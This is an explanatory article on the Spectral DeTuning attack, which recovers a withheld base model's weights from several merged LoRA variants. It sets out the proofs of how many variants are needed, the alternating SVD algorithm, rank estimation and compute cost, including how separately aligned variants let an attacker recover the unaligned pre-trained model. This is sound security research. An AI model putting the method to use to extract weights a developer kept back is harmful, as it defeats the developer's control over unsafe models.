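# Recovering a base model's weights from its LoRA fine-tuned variants

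## What is hidden, and what does the attacker see?

A base model is a neural network before a given round of fine-tuning. For a language model, the base is usually the product of pre-training, a long first stage in which the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes unsafe material. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that developers use to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, adopt a style or do one job well. It produces a variant of the base with the same architecture but somewhat different weights. Some developers publish only the variant and withhold the base, partly because the base has had no safety training.

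*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that publishing only fine-tuned variants of a base model does not always keep the base secret. If a developer made several variants of one base by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method that uses relatively few computing resources, the published weights can be enough to compute the base's weights. The paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, introduced an algorithm for doing this, called Spectral DeTuning. Almost no other work has addressed the problem directly.

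The "base" is the model that the LoRA variants were fine-tuned from, which may not be the original pre-trained model. For example, a developer might pre-train a model, fine-tune it to follow instructions, and then use LoRA to make five products from it. An attacker who works backwards from those products recovers the instruction-tuned model, not the pre-trained one.

### Weight matrices and rank

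Most of a language model's weights are stored in matrices, or tables of numbers. A layer multiplies a list of k numbers, x, by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns to produce a list of d numbers, Wx. Large models contain hundreds of these matrices, with d and k in the thousands, and recovering the base model means recovering all of them.

The attack depends on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions in it. The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank one because its second row repeats the first. In any rank-one matrix, all the rows are multiples of a single row, so the matrix equals one column times one row. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has rank two because neither row is a multiple of the other. Two is the highest rank a 2 by 2 matrix can have, so this matrix is called full-rank.

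The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. For the matrix just given, the pieces are:

```
[ 2  1 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  0.5  -0.5 ]
[ 1  2 ]  =  [ 1.5  1.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

The sizes of the pieces, called singular values, are 3 and 1. Dropping the smaller piece leaves a rank-one matrix with 1.5 in every position, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. Each of the four entries is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1, the square of the dropped singular value. For a matrix of any size, keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r.

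### How LoRA changes a layer

In full fine-tuning every weight may change, and each variant is a complete new set of numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found this impractical for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that takes up 350 gigabytes per copy. They guessed that the change which fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has low rank even though the matrix itself does not, and they built the guess into the training method:

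1. The developer freezes W. Nothing in the fine-tuning alters it.
2. Alongside W the developer adds two thin matrices, B of size d by r and A of size r by k, where r is far smaller than d or k. The layer's output becomes Wx + BAx.
3. B starts at zero and A at random values. The product BA is therefore zero at first, and the model begins as an exact copy of the base. Training then adjusts B and A.
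4. When training is over, the developer can add the product into the frozen matrix, W' = W + BA, and use W' as an ordinary weight matrix from then on.

The fourth step is merging. A merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model because the layer again needs only one multiplication.

The update BA has the same d by k shape as W. Its rank is at most r, because each of its columns is a linear combination of the r columns of B. Hu and colleagues also scale the update by a constant, which doesn't change its rank and can be absorbed into B.

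If d = k = 4096 and r = 64, the rank Horwitz and colleagues used to fine-tune Mistral-7B (an open language model with about seven billion weights), then B and A each hold 4096 × 64 = 262,144 numbers, or 524,288 in total. The full matrix W holds 4096 × 4096, about 16.8 million, so LoRA trains one number for every 32 in W. Hu and colleagues found that a much lower rank, one or two, was enough on GPT-3, in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. With r = 4 and only some of the attention matrices adapted, the storage they needed per variant fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

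The method has kept this form. *BaLoRA* (2026), which develops a Bayesian version, starts from the same frozen matrix and pair of trained factors and ends with the same merge. The small number of trained parameters matters as much to the attacker as to the developer. About half a million numbers completely describe a LoRA update to this matrix, compared with 16.8 million for a full update.

### Merged weights and separate adapters

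Merging hides where the base ends and the update begins. Suppose that a published variant contains the small matrix from before, and that the update has rank one. Both of these splits into base plus update fit:

```
[ 2  1 ]     [ 1  0 ]     [ 1  1 ]           [ 3  0 ]     [ -1   1 ]
[ 1  2 ]  =  [ 0  1 ]  +  [ 1  1 ]     or    [ 0  3 ]  +  [  1  -1 ]
```

The two bases are quite different, but both updates have rank one, and the merged matrix gives no reason to prefer either. The merge leaves no visible trace at full scale either, because weight matrices typically have full rank, as Hu and colleagues note, and adding a rank-64 update to a full-rank matrix ordinarily produces another full-rank matrix. A developer who still has B and A can undo the merge by subtracting BA, which Hu and colleagues recommend as a quick way to switch a running model from one task to another. Someone who has only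 one merged matrix knows the sum but neither W nor BA. According to Horwitz and colleagues, developers had tacitly assumed that nobody could recover W from it.

Developers also publish LoRA fine-tunes in a second form, as a small file called an adapter that contains only B and A. In an example from Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, an introduction to the model-hosting company's fine-tuning library, the adapter takes about 6 megabytes and the full model about 700. An adapter is useless alone because it contains the update but no part of W. As Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains, the loading software finds the base's name in the adapter's configuration file, loads that base, and attaches the adapter to it. Anyone who can use the adapter on their own machine therefore already has the base, so there is nothing to recover.

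Developers publish merged weights when users are not supposed to have the base model, or simply do not have it. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* suggests merging in that situation and lists among the drawbacks that the user cannot unmerge the result. A developer who wants to keep the base hidden has to withhold the adapter of every merged variant it publishes, because anyone with both could recover the base from that variant alone, with one subtraction per layer.

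### The attack as Horwitz and colleagues posed it

The attacker, in the usual language of security research, is anyone who tries to get at what the developer kept back. Here the attacker has downloaded n merged variants of one base. Write W'_i for the matrix of variant i in some layer and M_i for its update. The attacker's position in that layer is then:

W'_i = W + M_i, for i = 1, …, n, where each M_i has rank at most r.

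The downloaded files contain only what is on the left. The attacker does not have W, the updates, or the factors B and A from which the developer built each update. Horwitz and colleagues at first treat the rank r as known, and later estimate it from the variants. The attacker also has no pre-training or fine-tuning data and never runs a model. The attack consists of arithmetic on stored matrices, one layer at a time.

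Recovering W depends on the assumptions that the developer fine-tuned all the variants from the same W and that every update has low rank. The low-rank assumption rules out candidates for W. If the updates could have any rank, any matrix could be the base, because setting each M_i to the difference between W'_i and that matrix would satisfy the equations.

LoRA leaves many layers unchanged, and these layers are identical in every variant. By comparing the files, the attacker can see which layers the developer adapted and read the base weights of all the others directly. In their Mistral-7B experiments, Horwitz and colleagues adapted 128 matrices, four in each of the model's 32 attention blocks, which left the rest of the base weights visible in every variant.

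Horwitz and colleagues say the attack succeeds with precision ε if the distances between the true and recovered matrices, added up over all the adapted layers, come to less than ε. Since distances are never negative, a single layer that is off by ε or more makes the attack fail. A real attacker could not apply this standard, having no W to compare with. Horwitz and colleagues applied it by testing on models whose bases are public and treating those bases as hidden.

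### Model extraction and retraining

Researchers had been "stealing" models for years, but mostly in a different sense. In model extraction, the attacker can reach a model only through an API, the interface through which a company sells access to it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) separates attempts to copy what such a model does from attempts to recover its parameters or architecture, and *JudgeStealer* (2026) draws the same distinction. To copy the behaviour, an attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and trains another model on them. One attack that *JudgeStealer* describes used ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers on a single task to train RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model. The copy may do the task well, but it does not have the original model's weights.

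Recovering parameters through an API is closer in aim to weight recovery, but much harder to extend to a whole model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last layer turns a hidden state of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so a matrix of the scores for any number of prompts has rank at most h. Carlini and colleagues collected the scores for more than h prompts and took the SVD of the matrix. Rounding errors turn singular values that should be zero into very small nonzero ones, so they found h by counting the values before the sharpest drop. The same decomposition gave them the last layer's matrix up to an unknown transformation. Recovering the whole matrix cost under 20 dollars for OpenAI's ada and babbage models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack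 harder.

Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can remove the unknown transformation and determine the last layer exactly from the outputs of a transformer, the architecture of current language models. A suitable rotation of the hidden states, undone in the last layer, changes the weights but not the outputs. This limit does not apply to weight recovery from LoRA variants, because the attacker reads the variants' matrices directly. Because LoRA freezes W, each variant still expresses its weights in the base's own coordinates. Exact recovery is therefore at least a sensible goal for every layer.

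Someone who holds an open variant can also train it further until it acts like a base model. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that the researcher Jack Morris had done this with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Such a model may serve many of the purposes of a base model, but its weights come from new training and need not match the ones OpenAI started from. Weight recovery aims to recover the original matrix without any training. Its success depends first on how many variants the developer has published.

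## How many variants are needed to determine the base weights?

Three variants are enough to determine W if their updates differ from one another in a precise linear-algebraic sense, but two are not enough, however small the updates are. Both results follow from the setting of Horwitz and colleagues, in which W'_i = W + M_i and each M_i has rank at most r. Horwitz and colleagues treat the recovery of W as an optimization problem and test it by experiment, and they prove neither result. The derivations assume exact arithmetic and ignore the rounding of published weights.

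In each layer, the base matrix W is identifiable if no other matrix could be the base. A matrix V could be the base if every difference W'_i − V has rank at most r, because LoRA could then have produced all the published variants from V.

### Why two variants are not enough

A single variant does not determine W, as the two splits of the small merged matrix showed, because subtracting any matrix of rank r from W'_1 gives a possible base. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and r = 64, B and A contain 524,288 numbers. Multiplying B by an invertible r by r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged, which makes r² = 4,096 of those numbers redundant. The update therefore has r(d + k − r) = 520,192 independent unknowns, and the possible bases form a family with the same number of dimensions.

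Two variants seem to give the attacker enough equations to recover W. The unknowns are the 16.8 million entries of W and 520,192 numbers for each update, about 17.8 million in all. Each entry of each variant supplies one equation, which makes about 33.6 million equations, nearly twice the number of unknowns.

The count misleads because most of these equations repeat information that the others already contain. Subtracting one variant from the other shows how little is left:

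W'_1 − W'_2 = M_1 − M_2

W no longer appears in the known matrix, but the attacker could recover it by subtraction after finding M_1. The problem is therefore to split the known matrix into two matrices of rank r. The known matrix has 16.8 million entries, but its rank is at most 2r = 128, so 2r(d + k − 2r) = 1,032,192 numbers describe it completely. The two updates together have 1,040,384 unknowns, which is 2r² = 8,192 more than the known matrix can determine.

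Two variants always allow the wrong answer V = W + M_1 + M_2. Since W'_1 = V − M_2 and W'_2 = V − M_1, both variants lie within rank r of V, just as they do of W.

The remaining wrong answers come from dividing up the column space of the difference. The column space of a matrix is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding its columns, and its dimension is the matrix's rank. Suppose the difference has rank 2r, the maximum possible. Splitting it into two rank-r matrices then assigns an r-dimensional subspace of its column space to the first update and a complementary r-dimensional subspace to the second. Choosing an r-dimensional subspace of a 2r-dimensional space takes r² numbers, so choosing both takes 2r². Once the attacker has chosen both subspaces, only one split is possible.

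Two variants greatly narrow the search for W but don't determine it. Every base consistent with both variants agrees with W except in the 128 row directions and 128 column directions spanned by the difference between the variants. In suitable coordinates, this is a 128 by 128 block, about 0.1% of the matrix. Either variant already matches W outside this block, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Within the block, a wrong base can be arbitrarily far from W.

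Horwitz and colleagues expect that future methods will add constraints and so need fewer variants. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so an obvious constraint would be to prefer the base that makes the total size of the updates smallest. This could not, in general, reduce the number of variants needed to two, because W + M_1 + M_2 requires updates of the same total size as W does. To recover the base from two variants, the attacker would also need to know something about the base or how the developer trained each variant.

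### A false base in a 3 by 3 matrix

A small example makes the ambiguity concrete. Let the updates have rank one. The first adds 2 to the first diagonal entry of W, the second adds 1 to the second diagonal entry, and the third adds 3 to the third:

```
       W                W'_1              W'_2              W'_3

[ 1  2  0 ]       [ 3  2  0 ]       [ 1  2  0 ]       [ 1  2  0 ]
[ 0  1  1 ]       [ 0  1  1 ]       [ 0  2  1 ]       [ 0  1  1 ]
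[ 2  0  1 ]       [ 2  0  1 ]       [ 2  0  1 ]       [ 2  0  4 ]
```

Now consider a false base V, equal to W except for an extra 1 in row 1, column 2. Subtracting it from the variants gives:

```
    W'_1 - V            W'_2 - V            W'_3 - V

[  2  -1   0 ]      [  0  -1   0 ]      [  0  -1   0 ]
[  0   0   0 ]      [  0   1   0 ]      [  0   0   0 ]
[  0   0   0 ]      [  0   0   0 ]      [  0   0   3 ]
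```

The first difference has a single nonzero row and the second a single nonzero column, so both have rank one. An attacker with only these two variants cannot rule out V. The third difference has two nonzero rows that are not multiples of each other, so its rank is two, which rules out V.

Adding any other number in place of 1 also passes the test with the first two variants. More generally, let the false base add p and q to the first two entries of row 1, and s and t to the first two entries of row 2. Both differences have rank one or less exactly when p = 2t and qs = 2t(t − 1). These two equations leave two of the four numbers free, which matches the formula 2r² for r = 1. For example, setting t = 1 and q = s = 0 gives p = 2, and the false base is then W + M_1 + M_2.

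Horwitz and colleagues minimize the total squared error from approximating each variant as a shared matrix plus a matrix of rank r. With two variants, that error is zero at every one of these false bases, so an attacker couldn't tell from a perfect fit whether the recovered base was correct.

### Why three variants can be enough

Let C_1, C_2 and C_3 be the column spaces of the three updates. They are linearly independent if no nonzero vector in one is a sum of vectors from the other two. The row space of a matrix is the span of its rows. If each update has rank r, and both the three column spaces and the three row spaces are linearly independent, then W is the only possible base. Three independent spaces of dimension r need 3r dimensions, so 3r can be at most the smaller of d and k. For r = 64, 3r is 192, far below 4096.

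To prove it, let V be any matrix that fits all three variants, and let N_i = W'_i − V be the update for variant i if V were the base matrix. Each N_i has rank at most r.

1. Subtracting two variants removes the base, whichever base it is: N_1 − N_2 = W'_1 − W'_2 = M_1 − M_2. Because the column spaces and row spaces of M_1 and M_2 are independent, this difference has rank 2r. Its column space is C_1 + C_2, the set of all sums of a vector from C_1 and a vector from C_2.
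2. The columns of N_1 and N_2 together span at most 2r dimensions, and they need all of them to produce a difference of rank 2r. There is no room for anything outside C_1 + C_2, so every column of N_1 lies in it.
3. The same argument with variants 1 and 3 puts every column of N_1 in C_1 + C_3.
4. Since the three spaces are independent, the only vectors that lie in both C_1 + C_2 and C_1 + C_3 are those of C_1. The columns of N_1 therefore lie in C_1. By the same reasoning, the columns of N_2 lie in C_2.
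5. By definition, N_1 − M_1 and N_2 − M_2 both equal W − V. The columns of the first lie in C_1 and those of the second in C_2, and these spaces have only the zero vector in common. So W − V is zero.

The proof also gives a way to compute W. In the example, W'_1 − W'_2 = diag(2, −1, 0), so its column space consists of the vectors whose third entry is zero. Similarly, W'_1 − W'_3 = diag(2, 0, −3), and its column space consists of the vectors whose second entry is zero. The two spaces share only the vectors whose second and third entries are both zero, and the columns of the first update, M_1, must lie in this intersection. Keeping the first row of W'_1 − W'_2 and setting the other rows to zero gives M_1 = diag(2, 0, 0). Subtracting M_1 from W'_1 gives W.

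*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies similar algebra to systems that run a private model on a user's device and hide each weight matrix under a low-rank mask, which they change from time to time. The fixed matrix corresponds to W and the masks to the updates. Zhou, Li and colleagues found the masks by intersecting column spaces, although those systems also reorder and rescale the columns, which complicates the attack.

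The proof still works if the updates have different ranks, as long as the attacker uses the right rank limit for each one. If the attacker allows rank r + 1 for every update of true rank r, then W plus any rank-one matrix also fits every variant, so adding variants doesn't make the solution unique. The attacker can calculate the right limits from the variants. When the updates are independent, the rank of W'_1 − W'_2 is r_1 + r_2, and likewise for the other pairs, so three variants give three equations for the three ranks, while two variants give only the sum of their ranks.

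An attacker who knows r can also check the independence condition. All three pairwise differences should have rank 2r, and placing W'_1 − W'_2 and W'_1 − W'_3 side by side should give a matrix of rank 3r.

At higher ranks, a shortage of equations can prevent the attacker from determining W, although having enough equations does not guarantee success. Suppose r were 2048 in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Each update would have about 12.6 million unknowns of its own, so each variant would leave only 4.2 million equations for determining the 16.8 million entries of W. The attacker would need at least four variants.

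With exact data, at least three variants are needed, though an actual algorithm may need more. Horwitz and colleagues used between five and twelve in their main experiments.

### Are real updates independent?

The condition would be certain to hold for small enough 3r if the updates pointed in random directions. But the directions produced by training aren't random, and variants of the same base may well have learned related things.

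A rank-r update BA has the column space of B and the row space of A. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) compared these factors across fine-tunings of RoBERTa-large that differed in task, random starting values, or both. The B matrices were similar only between runs on the same task, and the A matrices were similar only between runs with the same starting values.

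The attacker's best case is a set of variants that a developer trained for different purposes from different random starts. Horwitz and colleagues used a less favourable set for their language-model variants. They trained 15 models on random 80% samples of a single dataset, with a different random seed for each, which is closer to repeating one task. Similar B matrices can still meet the independence condition, because their column spaces can be linearly independent even at a small angle to each other. But a small angle makes part of the difference between two variants very small, so the attacker needs more precise weights to detect it. The proof requires less than full independence of the A matrices, because it uses their row spaces only two at a time.

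There is one realistic way for the condition to fail completely. Zhu and colleagues found that a developer can leave A at its random starting value, train only B, and get similar performance. Suppose a developer did this with the same A for every variant. Then for any matrix Y of size d by r,

W'_i = W + B_i A = (W + YA) + (B_i − Y)A.

Every matrix of the form W + YA is therefore a possible base, however many variants the developer publishes. With d = 4096 and r = 64, Y has 262,144 entries, and the files determine none of them. The attacker can still compute Wx for any input x with Ax = 0, but the variants behave like the base on those inputs. Using a different frozen A for each variant would remove this protection.

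### The common ancestor

The main limit on weight recovery concerns whatever all the variants have in common. Suppose that every update contains the same part S, so that M_i = S + T_i. The published matrices are then

W'_i = W + S + T_i = (W + S) + T_i.

If every update contains the same component S, so that variant i is W + S + T_i, then W + S fits the variants as well as W does, usually with lower-rank updates. The files would be identical if the developer had started from W + S and added only T_i, so no method that uses only the files can tell which base was used. S also cancels out of every difference between variants, so an attacker who estimates the ranks from those differences will get the ranks of the T_i, and the three-variant argument will then give W + S as the only answer.

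The attacker therefore recovers the last set of weights that all the variants share. Suppose the developer aligned the model once, training it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and then made all the LoRA variants from the aligned model. The attack then recovers the aligned model but not the pre-trained one. This holds whether the developer used LoRA or full fine-tuning for the alignment, because S can have any rank.

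If the developer instead aligned each variant separately, starting from the pre-trained model every time, then the pre-trained model is the common ancestor. The separate runs may change the weights in similar directions, but similar updates don't cancel as identical ones do. The part they nearly share can still be recovered in principle, but this requires the same precision as any other set of updates at small angles to each other.

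For language models, Horwitz and colleagues tested only variants that had been aligned separately. They made 15 instruction-following models from Mistral-7B by supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example conversations, and then trained each one further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. According to their description, each second-stage run started from a different first-stage model, so the 15 final models had no aligned parent in common. The results support the claim that an attacker can undo alignment when each variant received it separately, but they are not evidence about cases where a developer aligns one model and then fine-tunes variants from it.

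Branching after alignment protects the pre-trained model only if the developer is careful about other releases. Suppose a developer aligned a model with LoRA, then published several LoRA variants of the aligned model and two LoRA variants of the pre-trained model. An attacker could recover the aligned model from its variants. The aligned model is itself a LoRA variant of the pre-trained model, so the attacker would then have three such variants, which determine the pre-trained weights if their updates are independent. If the developer had instead aligned the model by full fine-tuning, the aligned model's update would have full rank and would not help the attacker recover the pre-trained weights.

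### Joint and individual variation in statistics

Statisticians have long studied a related problem, in which several data tables share some patterns and each also has patterns of its own. In *Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE)*, Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2013) analysed two tables of measurements on the same 234 brain tumours, one of the activity of 23,293 genes and the other of the levels of 534 microRNAs, small molecules that help to regulate genes. They split each table into a joint part, an individual part and noise. They found that the joint part had rank 5, while the individual parts had rank 33 for the genes and 13 for the microRNAs.

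This split also needs a condition to be unique. Lock and colleagues require the rows of the joint part to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the rows of the individual parts. Any split of the kind they consider can be rewritten to meet this requirement, so it is a convention for choosing among equivalent descriptions. Later methods for related problems use other conditions. *Triple Component Matrix Factorization* (2024) proves that shared, individual and noise components can be separated exactly if they overlap little. *Bidimensional linked matrix factorization for pan-omics pan-cancer analysis* (2020) relies partly on linear independence among the row factors and among the column factors, much like the condition for three LoRA variants.

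In JIVE, the gene and microRNA tables share a low-rank pattern across the 234 tumours, and each table has its own coefficients for that pattern. The tables can't contain the same joint matrix because they have different numbers of rows. In weight recovery, every variant contains the same matrix W, so the attacker can remove it by subtracting one variant from another, which isn't possible in JIVE. However, JIVE's orthogonality condition doesn't help the attacker, because W typically has full rank. Its rows then span the whole space, and only a zero update is orthogonal to all of them. The attacker also can't choose W by convention instead, because the developer started from one specific set of weights.

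The two problems treat anything common to all the individual parts in the same way. *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) requires that no row pattern appear in every individual part, though some of the parts may overlap. A pattern that appears in all of them counts as joint by definition, just as an update common to all the variants becomes part of the recovered base. The algorithms are also similar. Lock and colleagues alternate between estimating the joint and individual parts, holding one fixed while they calculate the other with an SVD, and Spectral DeTuning alternates between W and the updates.

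## How does Spectral DeTuning compute the base weights?

The three-variant proof finds W by intersecting column spaces, but rounding errors in the weights make those spaces inexact. Spectral DeTuning tolerates rounding better. It looks for a base and a set of low-rank updates that reproduce all the published variants as closely as possible. To find them, it alternates between two calculations that each have an exact solution.

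### The objective

Let V be the attacker's current estimate of W, and let N_i be the current estimate of the update M_i. In each layer, Horwitz and colleagues look for the V and the N_i, each of rank at most r, that minimize

‖W'_1 − (V + N_1)‖² + … + ‖W'_n − (V + N_n)‖²

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. This total is the loss. With exact weights, the true base and updates give a loss of zero, and no other base does if there are at least three variants with independent updates. With rounded weights, usually no choice gives exactly zero, but the problem still has a best answer, which should lie close to W if the rounding is fine enough.

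The problem is hard to solve because it is not convex. In a convex problem, the average of any two allowed choices is also allowed, and its loss is no higher than the average of their losses. Any choice that small changes cannot improve is therefore the best one overall. Here, the rank limit means that the average of two allowed choices may not be allowed. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average, diag(0.5, 0.5), has rank two. A search over V and the N_i together could therefore get stuck at a choice that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

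Each half of the problem is easy to solve if the attacker holds the other half fixed. For a given V, the best N_i is the rank-r matrix closest to W'_i − V. Finding it is also a non-convex problem, but *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (Davenport and Romberg, 2016) explains that truncating the SVD solves it exactly. For given updates, the best V is the average of the n matrices W'_i − N_i, because the average has the smallest total squared distance to them.

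### The alternating steps

The algorithm follows from these two facts:

1. Set V to the average of the variants.
2. For each variant, compute the SVD of W'_i − V and let N_i be the sum of its r largest pieces. Horwitz and colleagues call this the M-step.
3. Set V to the average of the matrices W'_i − N_i. This is the W-step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In its basic form the whole procedure takes about eight lines of Python.

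The starting average equals W plus the average of the updates. If the updates point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the average is usually closer to W than a single variant is, but its error has a higher rank. Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of loss in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, but their goal was to train a model that LoRA can easily adapt to new tasks. They proved that if T independent symmetric updates each have rank k, the average differs from the shared matrix by a matrix of rank kT. Twelve independent LoRA updates of rank 64 would likewise give an average whose error has rank 768. The later rounds therefore have to separate the updates that averaging mixed together.

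Neither step can increase the loss, because each finds the best values for half of the unknowns while holding the other half fixed. The loss also cannot go below zero, so it must converge. But it may not converge to zero, and V may not end up near W.

### An example with three variants

Let W be any 3 by 3 matrix, and suppose that each of three rank-one updates adds 3 to a different diagonal entry. The average of the variants is W + diag(1, 1, 1), so V starts with an error of 1 in each diagonal entry. For the first variant, the M-step looks at this difference:

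```
      M_1               V - W             W'_1 - V

[ 3   0   0 ]       [ 1   0   0 ]       [ 2   0   0 ]
[ 0   0   0 ]   -   [ 0   1   0 ]   =   [ 0  -1   0 ]
[ 0   0   0 ]       [ 0   0   1 ]       [ 0   0  -1 ]
```

The largest piece is the 2, so N_1 = diag(2, 0, 0). Subtracting it from the first variant leaves W + diag(1, 0, 0). The other two variants leave W + diag(0, 1, 0) and W + diag(0, 0, 1), and the average of the three is W + diag(1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The next round works in the same way, with 8/3 as the largest piece:

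| Round | Largest piece of W'_1 − V | Diagonal error of V after the round | Loss after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 26/9 | 1/27 | 2/81 |

Each round removes the error from two of the three diagonal positions in each variant's estimate of the base weights and leaves it in the third. Averaging the three estimates then divides the error by three, so after 20 rounds it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

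This is the easiest case because the updates are orthogonal and equally large, and all of the error lies on the diagonal. Suppose instead that V had an error of 1 in row 1, column 2, like the false base in the previous section. N_1 and N_2 would absorb the error completely, and only the third variant would correct it. The error would shrink to 2/3 of its size per round instead of 1/3. If the attacker had only the first two variants, the error would not shrink.

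Similar updates slow the algorithm down further. Suppose the three updates have orthogonal rows, but their columns are only 26 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.9). Once the error is small, its slowest-shrinking part keeps about (2 + 0.9)/3, or 97%, of its size in each round. The attacker would then need about 68 rounds to gain one decimal digit, compared with about two in the example. Twelve such variants would cut this to about 26 rounds, so additional variants can speed up the calculation even when three already determine W.

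### The rank scheduler

Horwitz and colleagues found that the basic algorithm could converge slowly and inaccurately when the updates had high rank, so they added a rank scheduler. The scheduler starts by limiting every N_i to rank one, then doubles the limit whenever the loss has gone about 15 rounds without improving. It sets the limit to the true rank r halfway through the run at the latest. Mistral-7B had rank-64 updates and 1,000 rounds, so the limit reached 64 by about round 500.

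Their explanation is that a low limit makes the algorithm deal with the largest components first. A slightly bigger example shows why this helps. Let three updates have rank two, each with a large part and a small part. The first adds 9 to diagonal entry 1 and 1 to entry 4, the second adds 9 to entry 2 and 1 to entry 5, and the third adds 9 to entry 3 and 1 to entry 6. After averaging, V has an error of 3 in each of the first three entries and 1/3 in each of the last three. The M-step for the first variant then starts from

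W'_1 − V = diag(6, −3, −3, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3).

With the correct rank of two, the M-step keeps the 6 and one of the −3s. The −3s come from the other two updates, which the starting average mixed in. The real second part of M_1 appears as 2/3, only the fourth-largest piece. Because N_1 absorbs a −3, the first variant does not help correct the matching error in V, as it should. If each variant absorbs a different one of these errors, the error in the first three entries falls from 3 to 2 in the first round and to 4/3 in the second.

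With the rank limited to one, the M-step keeps only the 6, and the same error falls from 3 to 1 and then to 1/3. The loss levels off at 2 because rank-one updates cannot include the small parts. The scheduler then raises the limit to two. By then, the errors left over from the large parts are far below 2/3, so the M-step picks the correct second piece.

The limit must eventually reach r, because an N_i of lower rank cannot represent the whole update. It must not exceed r, because then W would no longer be the only base that fits. If the limit in the 3 by 3 example were three, each N_i could equal W'_i − V exactly. The loss would be zero after the first M-step, and V would never move from the starting average. In published tests on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the scheduler made convergence faster and more precise.

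### Finding the ranks and the adapted layers

The attacker therefore needs the rank of each update before starting. Horwitz and colleagues estimate the ranks from the differences between pairs of variants. Whether or not the updates are independent, the rank of each difference is at most the sum of the two updates' ranks:

rank(W'_i − W'_j) ≤ r_i + r_j.

With n variants there are n(n − 1)/2 such inequalities. The attacker looks for ranks of at least one that satisfy all of them and have the smallest total. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that off-the-shelf software solves quickly.

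Suppose the true ranks are 8, 32 and 64 and the updates are independent. The three differences then have ranks 40, 72 and 96. Each r_i appears in two of the three inequalities, so adding them shows that the r_i sum to at least 208/2 = 104. The true ranks sum to exactly 104. No other ranks that satisfy the inequalities have this sum, because it requires all three inequalities to be equalities, and those equations have only one solution.

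Inequalities are safer than equations here because some updates may overlap, which lowers the rank of their difference. The equations could then contradict one another, but the inequalities would still be true. The estimated ranks could still be too low, and Horwitz and colleagues call the method a heuristic. In their tests on hundreds of combinations of LoRAs with different ranks, it found every rank correctly.

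Because the published weights are rounded, Horwitz and colleagues measure the rank of each difference between variants by looking for a sharp relative drop in its singular values, much as Carlini and colleagues did. The same differences reveal a variant made from a different base, because it differs from all the others by a full-rank matrix. When the variants have different ranks, each gets its own scheduler.

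Spectral DeTuning only has to run on layers that differ between variants. Horwitz and colleagues ran it on 24 matrices for a vision transformer (ViT, an image classifier), 264 for Stable Diffusion and 128 for Mistral-7B. A layer is also easy to recover if several variants match exactly there while others differ. The developers of the matching variants probably didn't fine-tune that layer, in which case the matrix they share is W.

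### Computing cost

Horwitz and colleagues report that a cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards (RTX 2080s) can recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes. They write in their code's documentation that a single card recovers a single layer in under five minutes, and that the time for the whole model depends on the number of machines. Mistral-7B has 128 matrices to recover, so finishing within five minutes could take as many as 128 cards. One card recovering them in turn would need at most about 11 hours.

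Almost all the computation is SVDs. Recovering Mistral-7B from eight variants in 1,000 rounds takes about a million of them, one for each variant, matrix and round. The number of operations in a full SVD of a 4096 by 4096 matrix is proportional to 4096³, but the M-step needs only the largest pieces. The published code uses a PyTorch routine that approximates just those pieces by random sampling, which makes the number of operations roughly proportional to 4096² × r. At r = 64 this takes about 1/64 as many operations, and the early rounds need even fewer because their rank limits are lower. The approximation makes the M-step slightly inexact, so the loss can rise by a small amount.

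The method also needs little memory. Since the layers are independent, the attacker can process them one at a time instead of loading twelve complete models at once. Twelve variants of one 4096 by 4096 matrix take up about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

### Does the algorithm always reach the base?

Horwitz and colleagues show by experiment that the algorithm converges but do not prove that V approaches W. The closest general theory concerns a method called averaged projections. For each variant W'_i, set i contains all matrices that differ from W'_i by a matrix of rank at most r. The true base lies in all n sets. The matrix W'_i − N_i from the M-step is the projection of V onto set i, which is the point in the set closest to V. The W-step averages the n projections.

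In *Local convergence for alternating and averaged nonconvex projections*, Lewis, Luke and Malick (2007) proved that this method converges to a point common to all the sets if it starts close to such a point and the sets meet there in a "strongly regular" way. The error is bounded by a quantity that shrinks by a constant factor each round. Strong regularity implies that the sets still meet if each one shifts slightly in any direction.

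LoRA variants do not meet the second condition. Shifting one of the sets amounts to changing the corresponding variant, and two sets can share a point only if their variants differ by a matrix of rank at most 2r. Even a small arbitrary change to one variant normally gives the difference full rank. The theorem therefore does not cover Spectral DeTuning, because the variants provide far more equations than unknowns, which is also why the attack is possible.

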